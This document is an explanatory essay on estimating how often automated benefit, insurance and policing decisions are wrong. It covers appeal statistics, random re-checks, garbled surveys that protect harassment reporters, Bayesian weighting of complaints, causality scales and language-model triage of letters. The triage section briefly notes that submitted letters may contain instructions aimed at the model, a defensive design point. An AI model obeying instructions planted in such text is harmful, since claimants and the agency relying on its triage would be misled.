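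Reversal rates also vary widely with the type of care. According to ADvancing States' *Office of Evaluation and Inspections Data Briefs*, a companion report found that insurers reversed 43 per cent of the inpatient rehabilitation denials that patients appealed, with rates for individual insurers ranging from 14 to 86 per cent. Differences in who appeals and how well they document the case may explain part of that range.

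### Re-checking decisions that nobody challenged

An operator can narrow the bounds by drawing a random sample of unchallenged decisions and having someone competent decide each one again. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) did something close to this for *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). It took a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed, and had experts review the case files. According to the American Hospital Association's summary (AHA, 2022), 13 per cent of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules.

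The insurers' trade association objected that the sample was "extraordinarily small". As Pandya recounts in a legal commentary, it noted that the inspector general had raised concerns about only 33 of 247 requests. But the precision of a random sample depends mainly on its size, and hardly at all on how many millions of denials it was drawn from. If the 247 requests are treated as a simple random sample, the rate is 13 per cent, with a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. The appeals cannot provide an estimate nearly that precise. A better reason for caution is that the sample covered a single week and 15 insurers.

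The review also suggests that appeals can be a misleading guide to how many denials are wrong. In 2019 patients appealed 7.5 per cent of denials and won more than 80 per cent of those appeals, so at least 6 per cent of all denials were successfully appealed. If 13 per cent of all denials were wrong, the other 7 points came from the 92.5 per cent that nobody appealed, and only about 8 per cent of those were wrong. This calculation is rough because the reviewers and the appeals staff applied different tests, but it suggests that people appeal mostly when they have a good case, and that the critic who applies the 80 per cent to all denials greatly overestimates how many were wrong.

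A re-check designed for the purpose would sample only denials that nobody had appealed. Suppose reviewers took 250 of those from 2024 and found 25 wrong, which is 10 per cent. The estimate for all denials would be

9.3% + (88.5% × 10%) ≈ 18%

Allowing for the margin of error in a sample of 250, the range is about 15 to 21 per cent, compared with 9 to 98 per cent from the appeals alone.

The reviewers have to re-decide actual cases. *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) describes a November 2026 review by UnitedHealth, whose plans had the highest denial rate among the large Medicare Advantage insurers in 2024. The company examined how its insurance arm writes its medical policies and found minor issues, but did not evaluate how staff and software apply those policies to patients. A review like this would miss every case in which the insurer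 applied a sound policy wrongly, even if there were thousands.

A re-check also lets the benefits agency estimate the reporting rate. Suppose the agency has confirmed 200 true reports, then re-decides 1,000 unchallenged cases, ringing each claimant for fresh facts, and finds 18 wrong. That suggests about 1,800 wrong decisions among the unchallenged cases and 2,000 altogether, so roughly 10 per cent of victims reported. With only 18 errors in the sample, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 7 to 16 per cent. The estimate is precise enough to show that most victims do not report, but too rough to detect a modest improvement from one year to the next.

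### When people are afraid to answer

Re-checking works if the reviewer can find the error in the facts, or if the victim is willing to talk. It can fail when a caseworker tells a claimant to drop an appeal or risk losing other payments, because the file won't mention the threat and the claimant may deny it to a stranger on the phone.

A survey of garment workers in Bangladesh shows how much harassment direct questions can miss. Twenty per cent of the workers said they had witnessed physical harassment, but only 1 per cent said they had experienced it. For sexual harassment, the figures were 11 per cent and zero. Several people can witness the same incident, which explains some of the gap, but not the zero for sexual harassment.

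*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) cites those figures and describes a theory that explains the silence. The economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel developed it for reports that nobody can verify. In the theory, a head office wants to stop misconduct, a supervisor may commit it, and a worker sees it. The supervisor can threaten to punish anyone who complains. If head office steps in only when it receives a complaint, every intervention reveals that the worker complained, so the threat is credible and the worker stays silent. Few complaints may therefore mean that intimidation is working.

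The theory's remedy is for head office to loosen the link between complaints and interventions. If it sometimes intervenes when nobody has complained, an intervention no longer proves that the worker spoke. A supervisor who punishes workers after every intervention will then punish some who kept quiet, so silence no longer keeps workers safe and the threat of punishment deters them from complaining much less. But head office will sometimes act against supervisors who did nothing wrong, so the action has to be mild.

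### Hard garbling

A survey can apply the same idea to the answers it records. In hard garbling, the software records a random share of "no" answers as complaints and leaves every "yes" as it is. If the records leak, someone with a recorded complaint can say that the software put it there.

The operator can still work out how many people really complained. Let p be the share who answered "yes", g the share of "no" answers that the software changes, and y the share of complaints in the records. The recorded complaints are the real ones plus the changed ones, so

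y = p + (1 − p)g, which rearranges to p = (y − g) / (1 − g)

Suppose the benefits agency asks 1,000 claimants whether anyone on its staff has pressed them to drop a challenge, and sets g at 0.20. If the records contain 260 complaints, then y = 0.26 and p = 0.06 / 0.80 = 0.075. This means 75 people said "yes" and 925 said "no", and the software changed a fifth of the "no" answers, or 185, to "yes", which gives the 260 recorded complaints. Only 75 of those complaints (29 per cent) are real, and the agency knows how common the problem is but not which complaints are the real ones.

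The added noise makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 answers, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for a direct question that everyone answered honestly. An operator can recover some precision by fixing the number of automatic complaints in advance, for instance at two per team, but this weakens the protection. A supervisor who knows that number and sees four complaints in a leaked file can conclude that at least two people actually complained.

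Hard garbling is a variation on an older method, randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965. The respondent secretly rolls a die and, for example, answers "yes" on a one or a two and truthfully on any other number. Respondents can't override the randomness in hard garbling, but in randomised response frightened people disobey the die. Someone who rolls a one may still say "no" to be safe, and the more people do this, the more incriminating a "yes" becomes for those who give it. Boudreau and colleagues call Warner's method soft garbling and think it unsuitable for repeated use inside an organisation.

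They tested hard garbling with a large Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer whose managers wanted to know more about how supervisors treated workers. Interviewers surveyed 2,245 workers at two of its factories by telephone, 63 per cent of those they tried to reach. They asked each worker about threats, physical harassment and sexual harassment by the direct supervisor. The researchers randomly assigned workers to a direct question or to hard garbling, with or without two other measures. In one, the interviewer first chatted about family and hobbies to build trust. In the other, the interviewer did not ask for the supervisor's name or the worker's team.

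| Behaviour by the supervisor | Share reporting it when asked directly | Share reporting it under hard garbling, after correction | Estimated increase due to garbling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 13.6% | 45% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 5.7% | 290% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 7.7% | 271% |

The increases in the last column come from a statistical model that separates garbling from the other two measures, so they don't exactly match the ratio of the two shares.

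The other measures did little on their own. Building rapport had no statistically clear effect on any of the three outcomes. VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023) suggests that it may have helped women report sexual harassment and discouraged men, perhaps because the interviewers were women. Leaving out the supervisor's name led to a borderline significant increase in reports of physical harassment and had no detectable effect on the other two outcomes. Some evidence suggests that both measures helped a little when combined with garbling. These results give designers reason not to rely on a friendly tone or on collecting less data.

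The experiment doesn't prove that the extra reports were true. Deniability also protects someone who wants to make trouble for a decent supervisor, and the researchers had no independent record of what happened. But a false "yes" in a garbled survey achieves little, because nobody can punish a supervisor based on it, and underreporting is better documented than false reporting in this setting. The researchers think even the higher figures are probably too low.

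A rule that required two complainants before anyone looked into a supervisor would miss most cases. The researchers estimated that 40 per cent of production teams had at least one worker who reported sexual harassment, and that only 8 per cent of those teams had a second. An organisation can respond to a single garbled complaint with something mild, such as training for the supervisor or a more thorough annual review. VoxDev adds that dismissal would need further investigation, and that everyone should know in advance how the system works.

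### Colleagues who could confirm a report

Investigations usually need witnesses, who have their own fears. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) models this for Britain's National Health Service, where public inquiries have found about once a decade for 30 years that warnings were ignored and whistleblowers punished. At the Countess of Chester Hospital, for example, consultants raised the alarm about deaths of newborn babies, and executives made them apologise in writing to the nurse they had reported.

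In the model, a whistleblower reports a problem, colleagues decide whether to support the report, and managers accept it only if enough of them do. A colleague who gives evidence invites questions about their own conduct. If the problem was widespread, they may have taken part in it or failed to stop it. Ercole derives the severity a problem must reach before colleagues will support the report:

severity needed = [k + φH + (s / (1 − s)) × D] / B

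Here k is the time and friction involved in supporting a report, and φH is the harm a witness expects from scrutiny of their own conduct. The share of colleagues whose support managers require is s, D is what a colleague gains by staying silent if managers reject the report, and B is the credit, per unit of severity, for supporting a report that proves right.

The formula does not include the punishment the whistleblower faces. Protecting whistleblowers can therefore produce more reports without making colleagues more willing to support them, so managers keep rejecting the same kinds of cases. Heavier legal penalties for managers don't help much either if rejected reports seldom come to light. Each rejection may also weaken later reports, because a new manager who finds "unsubstantiated" on file, with no explanation of how that verdict was reached, will reasonably take the next report less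 seriously.

Ercole proposes publishing each hospital trust's record in handling reports and offering an amnesty to colleagues who give evidence, modelled on the leniency that competition authorities offer to cartel members who confess. Ercole deduces the argument from assumptions about what colleagues gain and lose, and the inquiries illustrate it without testing it. The amnesty is still worth considering for the benefits agency. A caseworker who confirms that the software miscounts part-time jobs may have to admit approving dozens of its decisions, and will find that easier if promised no disciplinary action. The US aviation system's waiver of penalties works in a similar way.

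### Hiding a report behind an inspection

Even when a channel is perfectly confidential, the action taken on a report can expose the person who made it. If an employee in a small office writes to a regulator and inspectors arrive two weeks later, the manager may guess who wrote. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner, July 2026) treats this problem mathematically.

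Suppose an independent body inspects one of the benefits agency's ten regional offices each month and wants to choose the office with the most reports since its last inspection. The managers can't see the reports, but they see every inspection and know the rule for choosing. Richter and Kusner require that adding or removing any single report change the probability of any sequence of inspections by no more than a small number, δ. If δ is 0.1, a manager who initially thinks a particular report is as likely to exist as not can guess correctly at most 55 per cent of the time after watching the inspections.

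Always inspecting the office with the most reports fails this requirement badly. If there are no reports and the body picks an office at random, each office has a 10 per cent chance of inspection. A single report about an office raises that office's chance to 100 per cent.

One remedy, which Richter and Kusner trace to Warner and to Chassang and Padró i Miquel, is to ignore the reports some of the time. With probability r the body picks an office at random, and otherwise it picks the one with the most reports. A single report can then raise an office's chance of inspection from 10 per cent to (1 − r) + r/10, an increase of 0.9 × (1 − r). To keep that increase within 0.1, r must be at least 0.89, so the body has to ignore the reports in about eight months out of nine.

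The same r applies even when the evidence is overwhelming. If one office has 50 reports and the others have none, the body still picks it with a probability of at most 0.11 + 0.89/10, or 20 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a random choice. The gain is exactly δ, and Richter and Kusner prove that simple randomisation can never gain more than that, however many inspections there are. The rule depends only on which office has the most reports. Because a single report can put an office in the lead, the rule has to add enough randomness to disguise one report, and it adds the same amount when there are 50.

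Under their alternative, the body adds random noise to each office's running total of reports, inspects the office with the highest noisy total and then restarts that office's count. The noise is large enough to hide one report but too small to hide a big lead. With ten offices, 12 monthly inspections and δ at 0.1, their formula implies that if one office has 20 reports and the others have none, it has at least a 96 per cent chance of being inspected first. The noise needed grows only slowly with the number of planned inspections. In simulations, the method did almost as well as always choosing the office with the most reports.

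This method does little for an office with a single report, because the report can be hidden only by giving it almost no influence. The Bangladeshi results suggest that lone victims are common, so the body would still need some inspections that don't depend on reports. Random re-checks of unchallenged decisions can also serve this purpose. If every office expects them, a reviewer's visit is weak evidence that anyone complained.

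The guarantee covers one report at a time, so someone who sends five has up to five times the exposure. It also assumes that the body choosing the inspections never leaks the reports. If it might leak them, it is safer to garble each answer before anyone stores it. Richter and Kusner had no data from real inspections, and their proof covers only the choice of office. Inspectors who ask about a single incident will give the reporter away, however randomly the body chose the office.

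## Judging how much one report should count

A claimant writes to the benefits agency, "I lost my flat because your computer cut my benefit by mistake." She may have invented the story or misread the agency's letter. The agency may have cut her benefit correctly, or it may have cut it by mistake but her landlord ended the lease for another reason. A clerk who asks only whether she is credible will probably settle all these questions by deciding whether she seems honest.

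### What "credible" can mean

| Question | In the claimant's case | What helps to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the reporter sincere? | Does she believe what she wrote? | What she told other people before she had a reason to complain |
| Could she observe what she describes? | She saw her bank balance, but not the calculation | Whether she was there and understood what she saw |
| Did the harm happen? | Did her benefit fall, and did she lose the flat? | A bank statement, an eviction notice |
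| Did the automated decision cause it? | Would she have kept the flat if the software had been right? | Dates, a fresh calculation, other possible causes |

A good answer to one question is weak evidence about the others. Tecuci, Schum and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the Believability of Evidence*, a textbook chapter for intelligence analysts, warn that analysts often treat an informant's competence as evidence of credibility, although neither implies the other. A caseworker who reports a fault may understand the software well but have a grudge against its supplier. The claimant may be honest, but her word is much better evidence about her bank balance than about the software.

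### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

Here the odds are the chance that the decision was wrong divided by the chance that it was right. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a report if the decision was wrong divided by the probability of that report if the decision was right.

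The agency gets 2 per cent of its decisions wrong, so before any report the odds that a decision is wrong are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Suppose a better channel has doubled the reporting rate from the earlier estimate, so that 20 per cent of people with wrong decisions now report them. Suppose the false reporting rate, which includes honest mistakes, is 1 per cent of people with correct decisions. The likelihood ratio is then 20% ÷ 1% = 20, so one report raises the odds to 20 to 49, a probability of 20 / (20 + 49), or about 29 per cent.

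The same result appears in a count of the agency's 100,000 decisions.

| | Wrong decisions | Right decisions | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 400 | 980 | 29% |
| Not reported | 1,600 | 97,020 | 1.6% |

If 2 per cent of decisions are wrong, and a report is 20 times more probable after a wrong decision than after a right one, 71 per cent of reports will still be wrong because there are so many more right decisions to complain about. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that a reporter is almost certainly right, but also a mistake to dismiss reports. A clerk who checks 100 reported decisions will find about 29 errors, compared with two in 100 decisions picked at random. Silence lowers the probability of error only from 2 to 1.6 per cent, so it is very weak evidence that a decision was right.

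Suppose the agency obtains a payslip that contradicts the income its software used. If such payslips turn up in 90 per cent of reported cases where the decision was wrong and 3 per cent of those where it was right, the likelihood ratio is 30. The odds of error rise to 20/49 × 30, or about 12 to 1, which is a probability of about 92 per cent.

Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if the payslip adds evidence beyond the report itself. A second letter from the claimant repeating the first would have a ratio close to 1, because someone who is mistaken will repeat the mistake. A payslip from the employer's own records does add evidence, because it is independent of the claimant's account.

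### Where the numbers come from

Random re-checks can supply the base rate, and re-checks of unchallenged decisions can supply the reporting rate. The result depends heavily on the false reporting rate, which is usually a guess.

| Reporting rate | False reporting rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability of error after one report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2% | 100 | 67% |
| 20% | 1% | 20 | 29% |
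| 10% | 1% | 10 | 17% |
| 20% | 5% | 4 | 8% |

To measure the false reporting rate, the agency has to find out which reporters had received correct decisions, but many investigations end without an answer. Suppose investigators confirm only 200 of the 400 true reports and file the other 200 as false. The agency will then believe that 14 per cent of reports are true, when the actual figure is 29 per cent. The payslip's ratio of 30 is also a guess until the agency has recorded how often payslips contradicted correct decisions and how often they contradicted wrong ones, over a few hundred resolved cases.

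The agency can estimate the 29 per cent directly by thoroughly investigating a random sample of 200 reports and calculating the share it finds correct. This estimate is accurate to within about six percentage points, but it goes out of date if the mix of reporters changes, for example after a television programme about the agency's mistakes.

The starting odds can also vary from case to case. Suppose 500 claimants have two part-time jobs and the software gets 50 of their decisions wrong. Their base rate is 10 per cent, and a single report from one of them has a 69 per cent chance of being right. An agency that applied the overall 2 per cent to everyone would underrate the reports that could help it find the faulty rule.

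Vaccine trials are a rare setting where researchers have measured something close to a false reporting rate, because some participants receive only salt water. *Frequency of Adverse Events in the Placebo Arms of COVID-19 Vaccine Trials* (Haas, Bender and colleagues, 2022) pooled 12 trials with 45,380 participants. After the first injection, 46.3 per cent of the vaccine group and 35.2 per cent of the placebo group reported symptoms such as headache or fatigue, a ratio of only 1.3. For symptoms at the injection site, such as a sore arm, the figures were 66.7 and 16.2 per cent, a ratio of about 4.

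Probably few of the people on placebo were lying. Headaches are common, and people who have just had an injection notice them and can easily blame the injection. The trials asked everyone about symptoms, so a benefits agency that waits for letters should expect a much lower rate of such reports. The contrast between headaches and sore arms probably carries over to complaints about benefits. Many things could lead someone to write "I have been worse off since your decision", but "you counted my March wages twice" is hard to explain unless something went wrong with the March wages.

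### How much trust to start with

None of a new channel's reports have been investigated yet, so the agency must choose how much weight to give them at first without a track record. Philosophers have long disagreed about how much to trust a person's word when there is no record of their reliability.

The philosopher David Hume argued in *Of Miracles* (1748) that we believe witnesses only because experience has taught us that what people say usually matches the facts. Trust should therefore vary with how reliable each kind of report has proved. Hume also thought that unusual events need stronger testimony, just as events with a low base rate need stronger evidence under Bayes' rule. His example is an Indian prince who had never seen frost and who, Hume says, "reasoned justly" when he refused to believe the first accounts of it.

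The prince was still wrong, and an agency that never checks its own decisions is in the same position. Errors seem rare to it because it has not looked for them. If the benefits agency believed a claim like the Australian minister's, that 99.2 per cent of debts were correct, it would estimate a 14 per cent chance of error after one report, instead of 29 per cent. The minister's figure was too high partly because some people with wrong debts had not complained, so relying on it would make the agency less likely to believe those who did.

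Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid thought that people are born with a tendency to believe what others tell them. *T. Reid's argument* quotes his objection that if trust came from experience, it would grow with experience. *Refining Reid's principle of credulity* describes his view that trust is instead unlimited in children, and that adults learn to resist it. This is a good argument about where trust comes from, but it does not establish that the trust is justified, since children also believe many false things.

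In 1992 the philosopher C. A. J. Coady argued that nobody can verify that testimony is generally reliable without relying on more testimony, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*. You check Alice's word by asking Bill, and Bill's by asking someone else. Coady concluded that testimony is a basic source of knowledge, in many respects on a par with perception and memory, as Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony* explains. On this view, a hearer may believe a speaker unless there is a reason for doubt. Critics reply that this permits gullibility, because it would let us believe an anonymous blogger we know nothing about.

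Each side identifies a way for a reporting system to fail. An agency that gives reports no weight until they have proved reliable, and investigates only reports with weight, will never find out whether they are reliable, so someone has to investigate the early ones on trust. But if the benefits agency accepted every report it had no reason to doubt, it would overturn 980 correct decisions to fix 400 wrong ones. Coady's defenders could answer that the low base rate is itself a reason for doubt. Once the agency knows its base rate, the two sides would therefore recommend much the same thing, and they disagree mostly about what to do before then.

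Another objection in the Encyclopedia is that the reliability of testimony varies by subject. People are very reliable about which music they like and less so about politics. The agency could therefore compromise by presuming that a claimant is right about what she witnessed ("I had no job in July") and waiting for a track record before giving much weight to what she infers ("your software is broken"). It could start with a provisional likelihood ratio, say 10, and replace it with a measured ratio for each type of report after the first few hundred investigations.

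### Testimonial injustice

The starting weight can also be too low because of who is speaking. In her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker used the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where prejudice makes a hearer give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. She does not include innocent mistakes about a speaker's reliability. One of her examples is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury disbelieves a black defendant despite strong evidence that he is innocent. For Fricker, the jury wrongs him by convicting him and also by failing to treat him as someone who can know and tell the truth.

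One objection is that Bayes' rule seems to require the agency to give less weight to reports from groups with higher false reporting rates. Suppose the agency's figures give a false reporting rate of 2 per cent for one group of claimants and 1 per cent for everyone else. With the same 20 per cent reporting rate, the group's likelihood ratio is 10, and a report from one of its members has a 17 per cent chance of being right instead of 29 per cent.

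It does so only if the other numbers are equal, and there is little reason to expect that. If members of the group are also twice as likely to report real errors, the ratio is back to 20. If the software gets 4 per cent of decisions about them wrong instead of 2, the probability is 29 per cent again even with a ratio of 10. A clerk who knows only that a group complains a lot can't tell whether its reports deserve less weight, the same weight or more.

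The 2 per cent may also result from earlier disbelief. If investigators insist on payslips, people who are paid in cash will be unable to prove true reports, and the agency will record those reports as false. It will then check and confirm fewer reports from the group, which will make its disbelief seem justified.

If a real difference remains after all this, the objection does defeat the claim that every group discount is a testimonial injustice, because Fricker's definition requires prejudice and so does not clearly condemn an accurate statistic. People still disagree about whether it is fair to believe one person less because of what others like her have done. The agency can mostly avoid the question, because group averages matter less as evidence about the individual case comes in, and a payslip with a ratio of 30 outweighs the difference between 10 and 20. Where the group is a race or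 people with a disability, discrimination law may forbid the discount. Starting from a higher base rate for people with two jobs is easier to defend, since it reflects how the software handles their cases, not how honest the agency thinks they are.

### Demeanour and style

The evidence does not support distrusting a witness for hesitation or for "too violent asseverations", though Hume gave both as reasons for suspicion and many caseworkers would agree with him. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 people who tried to distinguish lies from truths without training or equipment. They were right 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. They recognised 47 per cent of the lies but also mistook 39 per cent of the truths for lies.

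A verdict of "lying" therefore has a likelihood ratio of 47/39, or about 1.2. If 100 of 1,000 reporters were lying, a typical person assessing them would accuse 47 of the liars and 351 of the honest people, so 88 per cent of those accused would be honest. Being accused would raise the probability that a reporter was lying from 10 to 12 per cent. Even police officers, judges and psychiatrists score within about a percentage point of novices, according to *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection*.

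People struggle to detect lies in writing as well as in speech. In *I Told You So!*, Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) gave 246 people short true and false stories about bad experiences, as video, sound or a transcript. The format made no detectable difference. Participants judged 38 per cent of the false stories and 41 per cent of the true ones to be lies, so their suspicion did not help them tell the two apart. Sixty per cent thought that liars correct themselves more often than honest people do, but earlier research had found that liars do so less often. A caseworker with the same belief would trust a claimant less for writing "it was May, no, sorry, June".

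*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) found in a pooled analysis that people also tend to suspect those who seem incompetent or ambivalent. Someone who struggles with official forms can easily seem both.

The wording of a statement is slightly more informative than the speaker's manner. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* puts the best achievable accuracy from combining cues at about 70 per cent. If that held for lies and truths alike, the likelihood ratio would be 2.3, far below the payslip's ratio of 30. The paper also describes a simulation in which a slight bias towards publishing positive results was enough to produce the existing evidence even if nobody could detect lies.

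These experiments mostly used strangers and small lies, so people might judge honesty better in a long interview about a serious matter. Even so, neither a clerk nor a program should give any weight to demeanour, spelling, anger or polish when scoring a report. A chatbot may have written the letter anyway. Contradictions deserve a follow-up question because liars produce more of them, but so do people who are frightened or recalling something from five years ago. Dates and employers' names are useful because the agency can check them.

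### Did the decision cause the harm?

Knowing that a report is honest does not establish what caused the harm. Doctors face this problem whenever a patient falls ill after taking a drug, since the drug, the disease or another drug may be responsible. In 1981 doctors commonly used their own judgment to sort such cases into "definite", "probable", "possible" and "doubtful". Naranjo, Busto and colleagues (1981), in *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions*, asked two physicians and four pharmacists to classify 63 published cases this way, and any two of them agreed on only 41 to 57 per cent. Six weeks later the same people scored the cases again with ten fixed questions, and agreement rose to between 83 and 92 per cent.

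The Naranjo questions adapt fairly well to software. An answer of "don't know" scores zero.

| Question about a drug | Yes | No | Equivalent for an automated decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do conclusive earlier reports of this reaction exist? | +1 | 0 | Has an investigation already confirmed this fault in this system? |
| Did the reaction begin after the drug? | +2 | −1 | Did the harm begin after the decision? |
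| Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug? | +1 | 0 | Does the harmful result disappear when the agency corrects the disputed input or rule? |
| Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | Does it return when the agency restores the original input or rule? |
| Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 | Could a change in the person's circumstances explain it? |
| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | Does a clerk working by hand from checked facts reach the same result? |
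| Did tests find a toxic level of the drug? | +1 | 0 | Does the log confirm that the disputed rule affected this case? |
| Did it vary with the dose? | +1 | 0 | Is the harm larger when the error in the input is larger? |
| Did the patient react to a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | Has the system made a similar mistake about this person before? |
| Did objective evidence confirm the reaction? | +1 | 0 | Does a document confirm the harm? |

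According to LiverTox, a US government reference on drugs and liver injury, a total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful".

In the case of the claimant who lost her flat, her payment fell after the decision (+2), and nothing else explains the fall (+2). Correcting her income removes the cut (+1), and restoring the old figure brings it back (+2). A clerk reaches a different amount (+1), the log confirms that the rule applied (+1), and her bank statement confirms the loss (+1). The total is 10, so the software "definitely" caused the cut. If the agency knows only that her eviction followed the cut (+2), that court papers confirm the eviction (+1) and that she already owed rent (−1), the eviction scores 2, which rates as "possible". A single report can therefore be right about the error while the consequences remain uncertain.

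The example also shows a weakness in the adaptation. Giving a patient the drug again is informative because bodies vary from day to day. Software that always gives the same answer to the same input will repeat the result, so those two points add no evidence. Without them the cut scores 8 and drops to "probable". The agency should use the questions as a checklist and ignore the total until someone has tested the scoring on automated decisions. Software does have one great advantage over drugs here, because the agency can rerun a case on a copy of the system without harming anyone.

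Medical experience gives further reasons not to rely on the total. Murali, Suppes and colleagues (2021), in *Utilization of the Naranjo scale to evaluate adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 1,676 cases at a children's hospital and found that staff had answered "unknown" to four of the ten questions more than 85 per cent of the time. LiverTox cites a Spanish comparison of scales for liver injuries, in which two reviewers agreed on only 45 per cent of 225 cases using Naranjo's questions, compared with 72 per cent using a scale designed for the liver. Naranjo and colleagues found that raters disagreed most about alternative causes, and warned that raters who agree can all be wrong.

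The main alternative to scoring with points is the WHO-UMC system, which has six categories defined by descriptions. The World Health Organization's drug monitoring centre in Uppsala developed it with national centres.

| Category | What it requires for a drug | Equivalent for an automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Convincing timing, no other explanation, recovery after stopping, and a specific, recognised effect | A fresh calculation isolates a specific fault, and nothing else explains the harm |
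| Probable | Reasonable timing, other causes unlikely, recovery after stopping | Correcting the record removes the harm, but nobody has identified the fault |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but another cause could explain it | The payment fell after a software change, but the claimant's rent changed too |
| Unlikely | Improbable timing and a plausible alternative | The payment fell before the decision |
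| Conditional | More data needed or under examination | The agency is waiting for the employer's records |
| Unassessable | Information missing or contradictory, with no way to complete it | The employer has closed and no records survive |

Assessors start with "possible" or "probable", whichever seems closer, compare the case with the criteria, and move up or down a step if it fits badly. The resulting label is a judgement, and it can change with the scale used. *Adverse Drug Reactions in an Intensive Care Unit* (Masiliūnienė, Gumbrevičius and colleagues, 2025) reports that 19 per cent of 255 reactions were "definite" on Naranjo's scale, while 64 per cent of the same reactions were "certain" on the WHO-UMC scale. An agency should therefore not convert "probable" into a percentage and use it in Bayes' rule.

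The last two categories may be the most useful to copy because they separate cases with too little information from cases where the evidence points away from the drug. A single verdict of "unsubstantiated", like those on British hospital whistleblowers' files, covers both. If the benefits agency used that verdict, every claimant whose employer had lost the payslips would count as a false reporter.

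## Letting language models read and rate reports

The benefits agency receives 1,380 reports a year, or five or six per working day, so its clerks can read them all. A department with a hundred times as many claimants would receive about 550 a day, some in languages that none of its clerks can read. It may want to give part of the work to a language model, a program that learns to read and write from large amounts of text. Such models are usually given triage, which means sorting reports by urgency and type before anyone investigates them.

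### What each step can get wrong

Suppose a claimant writes in Portuguese that she stopped work in June, that the agency has counted wages for July, and that her landlord wants her out by Friday. A model could handle her letter in six steps.

| Step | Possible error | What it costs | How the agency could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate | "Until June" becomes "from June" | The agency checks the wrong months and rejects a true report | A translator redoes a random sample |
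| Summarise | The summary leaves out Friday's deadline | A clerk who reads only the summary never learns of it | A clerk compares a sample of summaries with the letters |
| Extract facts | The model records July wages that she denies earning | The agency recalculates her benefit from a false figure | The claimant checks the list of facts |
| Group duplicates | The model files her letter with complaints about a different fault | A rare fault disappears into a common one | A clerk pulls several files from each group and compares the causes |
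| Rank urgency | Her letter goes to the bottom of the pile | She loses the flat before anyone reads it | The agency records harm that happens while people wait |
| Rate credibility | A true report gets a low rating | Nobody investigates | Investigators check a random sample, whatever the rating |

The claimant can catch mistakes in the translation, the summary and the list of facts, because she knows what she meant. The agency could send her a few sentences in her own language ("You stopped work in June. You must leave your flat on Friday.") and ask her to correct them. But she never sees her place in the queue, so she can't catch mistakes there.

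Spot checks are also of little use for finding urgent letters the model has missed, because urgent letters are rare. Suppose 20 of the 1,380 letters are urgent, and the model marks 100 as urgent, including 18 of those 20. If a clerk rereads 100 of the other 1,280 at random, the chance of finding at least one of the two missed letters is about 15 per cent. A deadline by which a person reads every letter would protect those two claimants better.

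A mistaken credibility rating is the hardest error to discover, because nobody learns that the rating was wrong if the report is never investigated. Investigators therefore need to draw their random sample without looking at the ratings. At every step, the submitted text may also contain instructions aimed at the model, so the model should not be able to close a case or change a decision.

### VioGén: from an interview to a risk score

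Since 2007, Spanish police have used a program called VioGén to rank reports by urgency. When a woman reports that a partner or former partner has attacked or threatened her, an officer interviews her and fills in a form with 35 risk indicators, such as whether the man used a weapon. VioGén adds up the weights of the indicators that are present and converts the total into a risk level, which determines how much protection she gets. VioGén contains no language model, so it relies on the officer to extract the facts from the interview.

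*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm auditor Eticas, gives the cut-offs for an earlier version. A total of up to 9.4 meant negligible risk, and one above 45.3 meant extreme risk. The designers wanted to miss few dangerous cases, but they also wanted the number of women at each level to match the resources available to protect them. "Low risk" therefore partly meant that the police had more urgent cases. An agency that bases cut-offs on the size of its staff should say so, because most readers will assume that "low" describes only the danger.

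Officers could raise a score but not lower it. According to a 2014 study that Eticas cites, they left it unchanged 95 per cent of the time. That figure can't show whether the scores were usually right or the officers had stopped questioning them. Ujué Agudo, who studies how AI influences human decisions, has suggested finding out by having people record their own judgment before they see the software's.

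A 2024 New York Times investigation, reprinted in The Star, reports that some of the women with low scores were later killed. In January 2022, Lobna Hemid told police near Madrid that her husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. VioGén rated her risk as low, and she went home without further protection. Seven weeks later, he killed her. By 2024, partners or former partners had killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. The Times found risk levels for 98 of these women in court reports, and 55 had been rated negligible or low.

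About 83 per cent of active cases were at the two lowest levels in 2024. If the scores had contained no information about danger, about 81 of the 98 killings would have been at those levels, instead of 55. On these figures, a woman with a medium or higher score was roughly four times as likely to be killed as a woman with a lower one. The comparison is rough because the killings date from earlier years and police protection may have saved some women with high scores. VioGén did measure danger to some extent, but more than half of the women killed were still in the group that got little beyond follow-up calls.

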